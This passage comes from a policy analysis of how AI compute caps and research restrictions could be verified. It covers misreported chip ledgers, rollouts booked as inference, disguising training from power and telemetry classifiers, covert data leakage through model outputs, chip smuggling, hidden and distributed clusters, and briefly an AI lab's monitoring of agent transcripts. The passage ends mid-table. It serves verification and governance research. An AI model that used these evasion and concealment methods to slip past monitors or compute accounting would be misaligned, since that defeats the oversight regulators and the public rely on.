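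In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an outside reviewer, criticized an earlier self-assessment, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

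Safety work is even harder to measure. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For AI-driven research alone, the share was about 12%. Mint describes this as safety work, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it as safety monitoring. The difference would matter if a rule set a minimum share for safety. Using AI agents requires checking what they do, so if monitoring counted, a company could raise its safety share by doing more AI-driven capability research. Anthropic calls its figures conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. No rule currently depends on these figures, but once one does, someone other than the company should define what counts as safety work.

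### The Biopreparat case

A state can maintain a false label for much longer than a company can. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of biological weapons but allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. Judging compliance therefore requires judging the purpose of the work, and the treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and other medical products. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and its scientists worked on turning anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus into weapons.

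The label was believable because vaccine production uses much of the same equipment and Biopreparat also did genuine civilian work. The programme was exposed when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made them suspicious, but their hosts insisted that the work was peaceful. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992.

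The visits gave the experts physical evidence but did not settle what the equipment was for. An inspector at an AI company could face the same problem, seeing every project but hearing an innocent explanation for each. The convention bans microbes and toxins in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector can ask whether the stated purpose requires so much. A similar test would help at an AI company, where a team that uses 10,000 chips for three months to speed up a product with few customers should have to explain why the work needs that much computing.

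### Remedies and their costs

Scher proposes that organisations doing research close to the forbidden kind register their plans in advance. This mainly prevents accidental violations, but it also makes relabelling harder to excuse. If a team registers its inference code as a product improvement and an inspector later finds that code in a training run, the inspector can point to the discrepancy without arguing about the team's intentions. If the authorities had approved the training use, they would be responsible for the mistake.

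Registration works badly if plans are too detailed or too vague. OpenAI's research organisation uses agents for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day its human staff work, so it could hardly register each experiment. But a plan to "improve efficiency" over the next year would cover almost anything. Registering whole projects, with an amendment whenever the purpose changes, seems the most workable compromise. Reviews of medical trials are a precedent. They are slow, but Scher expects automation to make reviews of AI research much faster.

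Under his proposal for automated code review, an AI system would screen all research and production code, and possibly experiment logs and documents. It would report to inspectors only what bears on compliance, such as a new training algorithm in a program. The check would not depend on the team's official name or budget. It would be of little use for the banks' exercises, because the code is ordinary and the dispute is about the data.

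Hard cases would still need human judgement, but there would be far more material than people could read. Anthropic already has software that examines its agents' work for dangerous behaviour. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts, one or two in every thousand it examines, and passes about 50 to people, so a person sees roughly one transcript in every one or two million. A system for detecting forbidden research would have to be just as selective, and disputes about purpose are the cases software is least able to settle.

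Code review is probably most effective when the company trains its next large model. Scher suggests that inspectors examine training on monitored chips to check that every method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The company may have developed a new method as product engineering or safety research, but it has to use the method in a training run to benefit from it. The inspector then only needs to know whether the method is new. This requires a list of the secret methods that companies already had when the restriction began, since otherwise a company could claim that a new method was old. The check also misses faster inference and better tools, which make AI researchers more productive without new training.

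After testimony from people who took part in the work, records are the best evidence of its purpose. Scher would require companies to keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and to hand over selected records on request. He thinks companies would accept this more readily than resident auditors, but that it would provide weaker evidence. Records can show purpose because people explain in meetings why they want something and have to tell AI agents what to aim for. They will choose their words more carefully once they expect an inspector to read them. An inspector can partly correct for this by comparing the records with the company's products. For example, it would be suspicious if the records described a year of product engineering but no product had improved.

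AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety research. No one would need to judge whether the research was really for safety, because competitors would get any disguised capability research for free. The group would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress in capabilities was published. A regulator could also ban safety research outside the published share, so that companies could no longer use safety as an excuse for unpublished work.

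Each remedy has a price for companies that obey the rule:

| Remedy | Cost to secrecy | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Registering plans | The authorities hold companies' future research plans, which are worth stealing | Projects wait for approval and for amendments |
| Automated code review | Low if only findings leave the company, but the reviewing system needs access to everything | False alarms interrupt permitted projects |
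| Records on request | Inspectors read selected notes and code | More paperwork and less frank discussion |
| Compulsory publication | Competitors see the results and most of the code | Safety teams may avoid the company's real production code |

The last drawback in the table could defeat the purpose of the safety share. AI Futures Project expects that if companies had to publish all the code, they would keep their newest algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models people use. Requiring less transparency would avoid this but make it easier to relabel capability research as safety work. The group suggests instead that auditors check whether the work is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights in it. This would protect more secrets, but it would again depend on the auditors' judgement, which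 publication was meant to make unnecessary.

Publication also reduces, but does not remove, the incentive to relabel research. A company with ten times as many chips as its nearest competitor can make more use of a published training method, so it may still find the research worthwhile. No comparable scheme covers product engineering, so a company that wants to keep its results to itself would choose that label.

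Scher and AI Futures Project disagree about how research should be published under an international agreement. AI Futures Project has recommended making all AI research public, because that would discourage capability research and make verification easier. Scher suggests that the authorities review sensitive research before publication to check that it isn't forbidden. American law already keeps nuclear weapon designs secret by default, but a federal court ruled in 1996 that encryption source code was protected speech, so American courts might strike down a similar rule for AI. Scher's approach looks safer if there are many hidden clusters, since their operators could immediately use any published method. Full publication makes more sense if nearly all the relevant chips are monitored and the main worry is that known companies will mislabel their work.

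## Compute caps: misreporting the use of declared chips

A developer can register every chip it owns and still evade a compute cap by giving a false or misleading account of how it uses them. It can do this without a secret site, using chips whose location and number the verifier already knows.

### A ledger for 100,000 chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s in one declared data centre and must divide them according to the shares that AI Futures Project proposes. It reports using 70,000 chips for outside customers, 25,000 for safety research and 5,000 for improving capabilities. In fact, it has moved 5,000 of the customer chips to capability research, which doubles the number of chips used for that research while misreporting only 5% of the site.

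At 40% of their rated speed, the extra 5,000 chips perform about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day. That is enough for about 170 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each day, or a training run of 10^24 FLOP in six days.

The table compares the company's report with the truth. It assumes that each chip serving customers writes 2,000 tokens per second, a figure that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses for a large cluster. The power figures come from Kimpson, Baker and Graham's model in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). With their settings, a chip draws about 1,020 watts on average when training and 675 watts when serving customers. For simplicity, the table treats all research as training.

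| Quantity | As reported | In fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | 70,000 | 65,000 | −7% |
| Tokens written for customers per day | 12.1 trillion | 11.2 trillion | −7% |
| Average power of the site | 77.8 MW | 79.5 MW | +2% |
| Chips improving capabilities | 5,000 | 10,000 | +100% |

The only large difference is in the last row, which the verifier cannot measure directly. The mismatches in the other totals depend on how the company lies. If it reports 12.1 trillion tokens, 0.9 trillion of them have no customer or invoice. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, its invoices would be about $860,000 short every day. If it reports the true number of tokens, the invoices match, and the company only seems to run its chips 7% less efficiently than it could.

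A careful company would report the true number. To catch such a company, the verifier has to know within a few percent how many tokens 70,000 chips should produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this kind of estimate, of how efficiently a given cluster can do a given job, as an open research problem.

### Research booked as customer inference

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes an annual cap on the computing power each company spends on research and development. A regulator could roughly check a company's figure by subtracting the computing power it uses for inference from the total it owns. This check depends on an accurate inference figure, and felipecalerof acknowledges that a dishonest company could report research as inference. The proposal therefore adds a separate cap on single training runs, because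 a large run is harder to disguise. But final training runs use only about a tenth of research computing power, according to an estimate for one company in one year, so the second cap does little to prevent misreporting of the rest.

When AI systems do research, a developer can more easily misreport the computing as customer use, because the systems' own work is inference. A model that plans an experiment and a model that answers a bank's question do the same kind of calculation on the same chips. Measurements of the chips can't distinguish the two, so an auditor has to trace sessions to paying customers or read what the model wrote.

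Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because the model's many attempts at a task, called rollouts, are inference, and only updating the weights afterwards is training. If rollouts again take 80% of the chip time, 4,000 of the 5,000 misreported chips are doing inference. Even a perfect training detector would find only the other 1,000 chips, or 1% of the site.

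A rule therefore has to state whether rollouts count as research. Under felipecalerof's suggested principle, all computing power that the company controls, including what it buys from others, would count if the outputs benefit its research. This would cover rollouts and AI-written training data. But whether computing power counts would depend on what the company later does with the outputs, so the verifier would have to track the data as well as the chips.

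### An outside customer that returns the data

A company can also get its rollouts without falsifying the ledger. AI Futures Project describes how an outside firm could generate training data or run the rollouts, grade and filter the results, and send them back to the company. The firm is a real customer and pays its invoices, so every total in the table matches.

The returned data can be small. A customer using 5,000 chips for a month would receive about 26 trillion tokens. If it kept the best 1%, that would be 260 billion tokens, or roughly one terabyte of text, which fits on a single disk. The developer has to compensate the customer, by paying for the data or giving a discount. This creates contracts and payments, and people at both companies know about the arrangement.

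This would plainly violate the proposed ban on buying AI-generated data. AI Futures Project thinks interviewing and protecting potential whistleblowers might be enough to enforce its rules if the penalties are harsh. It would still prefer auditors who check that external inference is really external and that the company doesn't train on the results. Auditing is difficult because AI companies buy training exercises from many suppliers, and a supplier may have used an AI model to write them without telling the buyer.

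### Dividing the company

An absolute cap on each company gives companies a reason to split. If each of five subsidiaries gets the full allowance, the group gets five times as much. felipecalerof recognises this and says a regulator would have to prevent such splits or add up the use of related companies. The tax in that proposal has the same problem, since it rises with research computing power and exempts small users.

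A share rule is harder to evade by splitting, because 5% of each of five parts is still 5% of the whole. It fails if it applies only to frontier companies and one of them moves its research to an affiliate that doesn't qualify as a frontier company.

Splitting a company takes little more than legal work, but it is hard to hide if the parts stay under common ownership. The parts share owners, staff, code and chip leases, most of which appear in company registers or accounts. A group of formally independent firms that exchange results is harder to detect, because each may have a plausible reason to exist and their exchanges look much like ordinary cooperation between companies.

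A cloud customer can do something similar by splitting a large run among several accounts or providers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called this an unsolved problem for anyone trying to identify what customers are running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that providers can detect this splitting. But to detect it, each provider must be able to recognise training on its own chips.

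### Undeclared jobs between declared ones

The company could divert all of its chips for 72 minutes a day instead of 5% of them all day. It would gain little by reporting those minutes as idle. An idle chip draws 250 watts in the model by Kimpson and colleagues, so the site would draw about 77 megawatts more than the report implies, enough for even a crude power meter to detect.

The company would do better to exaggerate how long its permitted jobs take, for instance by reporting 24 hours for a job that took 22.8. It could plausibly blame the extra time on technical problems. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that overheating chips, busy processors and congested networks can cut a cluster's speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. One slow job therefore doesn't prove misreporting. The verifier has better evidence if jobs take 5% longer than they should for months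 and the maintenance records show no cause.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is meant to address all such false entries at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it in three steps. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the verifier checks that the register is correct, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

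How much chip time the verifier has to account for depends on the cap. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the total. To rule out one such run per quarter, the verifier would have to account for 99.7% of all chip time. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP takes only about 700 chip-hours, or three in every million. Accounting for chip time can therefore be used to verify a cap set as a share of compute, where an error of one or two percentage points may be tolerable, but it can hardly be used to verify a low absolute limit at a site this large.

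Power meters could provide an independent total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers the amount of computation rather than its kind, and derives a conservative upper limit on how much hidden computation is consistent with a power record. The limit is useful only if it is tight. In the ledger above, the misreported chips add 1.7 megawatts, so an uncertainty of just over 2% in the declared work's expected power draw would hide them completely.

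### Recognising training by its measurements

Workload classification means inferring what a chip is doing from measurements such as power draw, memory use or temperature. Training has a distinctive pattern because it repeats a cycle of calculating, exchanging results between chips and updating the weights. Training on a piece of text also takes about three times as much energy as only processing it, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model, and training does both.

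In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. A classifier used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it had not been trained on. But the method requires a probe on the chip's power supply.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, and the classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented disguises for training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, disguises designed with access to the classifier itself at first escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier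 caught 43–87% of such disguises, even for types that were not in its training data. When training ran on several chips at once, it caught at least 99.6% of the disguised runs. This is encouraging because serious research uses many chips, but the tests covered no more than eight at a time.

The method's false alarm rate was about 3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag around 2,000 of the 65,000 chips in the ledger that really serve customers. If all 5,000 misreported chips are training, most alarms are correct. If only 1,000 are training and the rest are generating rollouts, false alarms outnumber true ones by two to one. An operator who controls the software can also forge the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs tamper-resistant hardware.

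A meter outside the operator's control avoids the forgery problem. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one that measures a whole data centre at least twice a second and detects the rhythm of training, even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises they tried, only an extreme form of one was effective, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. The method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day.

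Scher and Thiergart expected that chip activity would be hard to classify from power draw if the evader was a well-resourced state. Kimpson and colleagues found that one disguise hid 88% of the periods from simple detectors without slowing the chips. Against their better detector, the operator had to use a disguise that made the model learn less from each step. In small experiments, the operator then needed 93–267% more computing power for the same result. At that rate, 5,000 misreported chips would do the work of only 1,400 to 2,600.

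This evidence deserves much less weight because all the power data are simulated, and the hidden run in the simulation uses 90% of the site's AI power. The permitted background includes smaller training runs that together use 5%. If a company misreported the use of 5% of its chips, its power data would look much like that background, so the verifier would need meters on individual halls or racks.

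A verifier could apply a stricter test by checking whether the measurements fit the specific job the operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach, using recordings that include training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. This approach suits the ledger better than a general training detector, because the company has already said what each chip is doing. Rollouts would still pass as inference unless the declaration were very detailed.

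### Re-running work and recording traffic

The verifier can also check the register by picking declared jobs at random, getting the code, model and data, and rerunning part of each job. If the results differ from those on record, the operator ran something other than what it declared. The reruns need a data centre that both sides trust, because the operator has to hand over its most valuable secrets.

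The verifier can check a small random sample of the records. If a fraction p of them is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which 3,200 checks detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% probability. If the company in the ledger invented 7% of its customer tokens, 41 checks would detect this with about 95% probability. If it instead exaggerated how long real jobs took, every record would describe a real job, and the verifier could detect the fraud only by rerunning jobs on the same hardware and timing them.

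The same proposal would make the records hard to rewrite afterwards. Taps on all the cables between a cluster and the outside world compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the data passing through. The verifier receives only the hashes and their timestamps, and the operator must store the data itself. Later, the verifier selects some hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters let each side observe the equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with.

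Recording traffic is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, but it doesn't stop the work itself. An operator could still leak information through small variations in the model's answers, at about 0.1 bits per token by the proposal's estimate. With 70,000 chips serving customers, that would be 14 megabits per second, or about a week to leak one terabyte, roughly the size of the largest open-weight models. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the proposal cites recent progress on that. But an experiment's result can be a single number that shows which of two methods worked better, and no realistic limit on leakage will stop that from getting out. Recording traffic therefore protects better against smuggling out a trained model than against secret experiments.

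Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but very slow links to the outside. Text, including the rollouts used in reinforcement learning, would get through, but the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together would not. The updated weights would have to travel back to the chips that generate the rollouts, and a terabyte would take more than two hours at an assumed one gigabit per second. The limit would therefore slow reinforcement learning on a large model without blocking it.

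### Reviewing declared training for new methods

Secret research is most useful to a developer when applied to a large training run. Scher proposes a review in which developers would submit all the code for training on monitored clusters, perhaps only for runs above a certain size. This could expose the results of secret research even if the verifier never saw the research itself. For example, a group might discover a better optimiser on a few hidden chips, but once it used that optimiser on a large declared cluster, the optimiser would be in the code submitted for review.

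The check works best against evaders with little hidden computing power, who depend on declared clusters to scale up their ideas. But the company in the ledger can use its 5,000 misreported chips to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a week without submitting any code, so the check has to be combined with compute accounting. Scher also notes that the check can't prevent anyone from developing a method in a secret data centre and using it there.

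Some research results would pass the review. Thousands of secret experiments might show which settings of a known method work best, or in what order to present the training data. The submitted code would then contain only familiar methods with unusually good settings. Inspectors could ask for records of the experiments that led to those choices, and a company that had none would have to explain how it chose so well.

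### Which checks are ready

Scher says that verifying chip use still needs significant research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly expects operators to be able to circumvent checks on or around the chips until that research has made substantial progress. The state of each check differs:

| Check | State of development | What it misses in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
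| Auditors comparing chip records with invoices | Usable now, if the company gives access | Real customers who return data |
| Classification from chip readings | Prototype, tested on up to eight chips | Rollouts, forged readings |
| Power meter for a whole site | Simulation | Training on a small share of the chips |
| Re-running sampled work | Basic method known; no data centre that rival states both trust | Real jobs with exaggerated running times |
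| Recording all traffic | Design, not yet tested in hardware | Experiments with very short results |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Rollouts, small experiments |
| Review of training code | AI code reviewers exist; nobody can yet prove that a review was complete | Training that the company never submits |

Within one country, embedded auditors may well be enough to enforce a share rule, since an auditor with full access can ask who requested a job and check the answer against the company's scheduling system. felipecalerof points out that AI companies already have to track their computing power carefully. A company that wanted to deceive its auditor would need to keep a second, false set of records, and its engineers would know about it.

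### When the cap weakens without any cheating

A fixed limit on training compute also becomes less restrictive over time, even if everyone obeys it. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C allows a model that would originally have needed C × g^t. With a threefold gain per year, a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier.

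*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates from 3 to 60 times per year, so threefold is the low end. The table repeats the calculation for both ends and for an illustrative value between them. The last column shows how far the cap would have to fall in two years to keep the same effect.

| Gain per year | A 10^24 cap permits after one year | After two years | Cap with unchanged effect after two years |
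|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^22 |
| 60 times | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

A legal run matches the training of DeepSeek-V3 after one year at the low rate and after about three months at the high rate. In the bottom row, the adjusted cap is less compute than many ordinary experiments use. The largest cluster that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves unregistered is 16 H100s. Running at 40% of rated speed, that cluster could complete a run at the bottom row's adjusted cap in about 12 hours, while a run at the top row's cap would take almost seven months.

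Barnett argues that a training threshold works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model trainable below the threshold is safe. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions. Governments first have to lower the threshold on monitored clusters, then find and monitor ever smaller ones. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, controlling computing power would probably no longer be feasible. Barnett considers efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse and concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also warns that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and recommends acting early.

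The direction of the argument is hard to dispute, but the speed of the gains is very uncertain. The ends of the range differ by a factor of 400 over two years. Past gains came from a fast-growing industry with few restrictions, and some of the most important methods help less in small runs than in large ones. A compute cap that also limits experiments would probably slow the gains, while capable AI researchers could speed them up.

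This uncertainty also helps evaders. Suppose that one year into an agreement, a company declares a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but the model performs as well as one that would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the agreement began. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the company has used either a secret method or almost seven times the computing power it declared, but if efficiency improves twentyfold or more, it may have done nothing wrong. Efficiency gains also increase the reward for cheating. At threefold a year, the 5,000 misreported chips can do after one year what would have taken 15,000 at the start.

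## Undeclared clusters, large and small

Meters, audits and code reviews don't work on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. An evader must first get such chips, and can then gather them in one large hidden data centre or spread them over many small sites linked by the internet.

### Where a state would get the chips

The simplest evasion is to leave some chips out of the declaration when an agreement begins. Barnett warns that governments expecting an agreement may stockpile chips in advance, and that some may have many chips in military data centres they are unwilling to open. Even an honest state cannot prove to its rivals that its closed military sites contain no AI chips.

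*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI to estimate how many chips could be missing. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

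Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15% of the chips. An earlier list of clusters covered 10–20% of the world's computing power in early 2025, and Epoch AI called the list's coverage of Chinese companies particularly poor.

New chips are harder to hide than chips that manufacturers have already sold. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. A state with known factories could under-report their output instead. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly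 made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, compared with about a million Nvidia chips delivered legally. An Ascend 910B is about a third as fast as an H100, so hiding a tenth of that output would have provided the equivalent of roughly 6,500 H100s.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling past those restrictions is the best available evidence of how well a government can keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which is generally legal.

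Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

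The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 25% of smuggling is discovered, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Almost 90% of the alleged total also comes from just two cases, one involving servers from the American company Super Micro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

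Earlier estimates are similar in size, but they are not independent evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, collected reports that pointed to tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024, including one order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate to calculate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the same model for its grey market figure.

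Smuggled chips belong to many buyers rather than forming one hidden cluster, and selling them is legal in China, so the Chinese government could probably find most of them if it wanted to. A foreign verifier would have a harder time, because the chips may be missing from the sales and financial records that would normally show where they went.

### What the court cases show

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, in a case prosecutors called the first of its kind. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025. The company had almost no assets but received more than $50 million in wire transfers linked to China. These payments left a clear record, and police arrested Hsu the month the scheme ended.

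The Super Micro case took longer. The indictment describes a conspiracy that began around October 2023 and aimed to divert technology worth about $2.5 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. In December 2025, the broker Ting-Wei Sun allegedly helped present dummy servers to an American inspector after the real ones had gone to China. Prosecutors brought charges in March 2026, and Sun pleaded guilty in October. The company is not a defendant. Its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial on November 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

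The charges came almost two and a half years after the alleged start of the conspiracy, which is too late for a limit meant to provide one year of delay. The penalties may not deter much either. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California court sentenced one defendant in June to a year and a day in prison, while smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

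A verifier can look for signs of chip smuggling in trade statistics without inspecting any sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A verifier can use it to decide which trade route to investigate, but not to find the building where the chips are held.

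### Finding a large site

A large data centre is hard to hide mainly because it has to get rid of its heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but cooling them takes rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower, so this equipment looks out of place on such a small building. Smaller clusters use more ordinary equipment, as Koopmanschap and Barten show:

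| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What looks similar from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Very few buildings of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

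Joshua Clymer tested an automatic classifier on satellite images of data centres. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because the chips give off so much heat. But heat and power use can't show what the chips are computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that AI training uses power in much the same way as climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

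Grid data have the same weakness. A utility will notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much. American officials have identified 137 such mines. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for a verifier to check each one. But a load of 0.1 megawatts is typical of a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. A state could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than that.

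*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that suppliers' documents could also reveal an undeclared site, because data centres contain many specialised components besides chips. It suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, to make sure that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms full of chips.

A verifier can also count chips before it looks for buildings. It starts with the number of chips that factories have made, subtracts those it has seen at declared sites and those that have verifiably been destroyed, and treats the rest as potentially hidden. Unlike satellite images, this method works equally well for clusters of any size. But the count has to be extremely accurate, because an error of 1% in a stock of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips.

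### How much a state could hide

Published estimates of how large a cluster a state could hide vary widely. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a state with the necessary chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They treat the million or so untraceable chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines seabed data centres as a hiding place and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

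AI Futures Project estimates a country's total number of hidden chips. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China jointly control AI chips and locate existing ones through visible data centres and manufacturers' customer records. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the group expects this to find 98.5% of them. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips out of today's stock, and more if the stock keeps growing until an agreement begins. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains in its modelling of them.

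Even 5,000 H100s, the lowest of these estimates, are enough to break the draft agreement's training ban, since at 40% of their rated speed they reach 10^24 FLOP in six days. They would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, while 100,000 H100s would need a month. Searching for large sites can therefore prevent a secret project from matching the largest known developers, but it cannot enforce a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP.

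### Many small sites

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange enormous amounts of data after every step, so developers keep them close together and connect them with fast cables. Distributed training reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its copy has changed. The sites average these changes and continue training. They exchange so little data that an ordinary internet connection is enough.

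*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated what a developer could train this way if every site stayed within 16 H100-equivalents, the limit above which the draft agreement requires registration. The draft also covers separate chips networked to work together, so such a run would already be illegal. But an inspector who found one site would see only a small cluster that anyone may own, and the owner could deny that it was part of a network.

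The simulation applies two discounts to the operations that the chips perform:

- C_local = C_throughput × η
- C_quality = C_local × χ

The first discount, η, covers the losses from spreading the work. The copies drift apart between exchanges, compression loses some detail, and averaging many copies works less well than training a single one. Applying this discount gives C_local, which Rahman calls raw compute. The second discount, χ, reflects the limited memory at each site. An evader with many sites has to train a model too small for the available computing power, and so gets less out of it. Quality-adjusted compute, C_quality, is the amount of ordinary, well-planned training in one data centre that would produce an equally good model.

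Rahman looked for the cheapest way to reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and two legal thresholds that don't ban anything. Training above 10^25 FLOP brings extra safety duties under the EU's AI Act, and above 10^26 FLOP it brings transparency duties under California's SB 53. The table's operations column is calculated from Rahman's figures by dividing raw compute by η.

| Threshold in FLOP | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Raw compute | Quality-adjusted compute |
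|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
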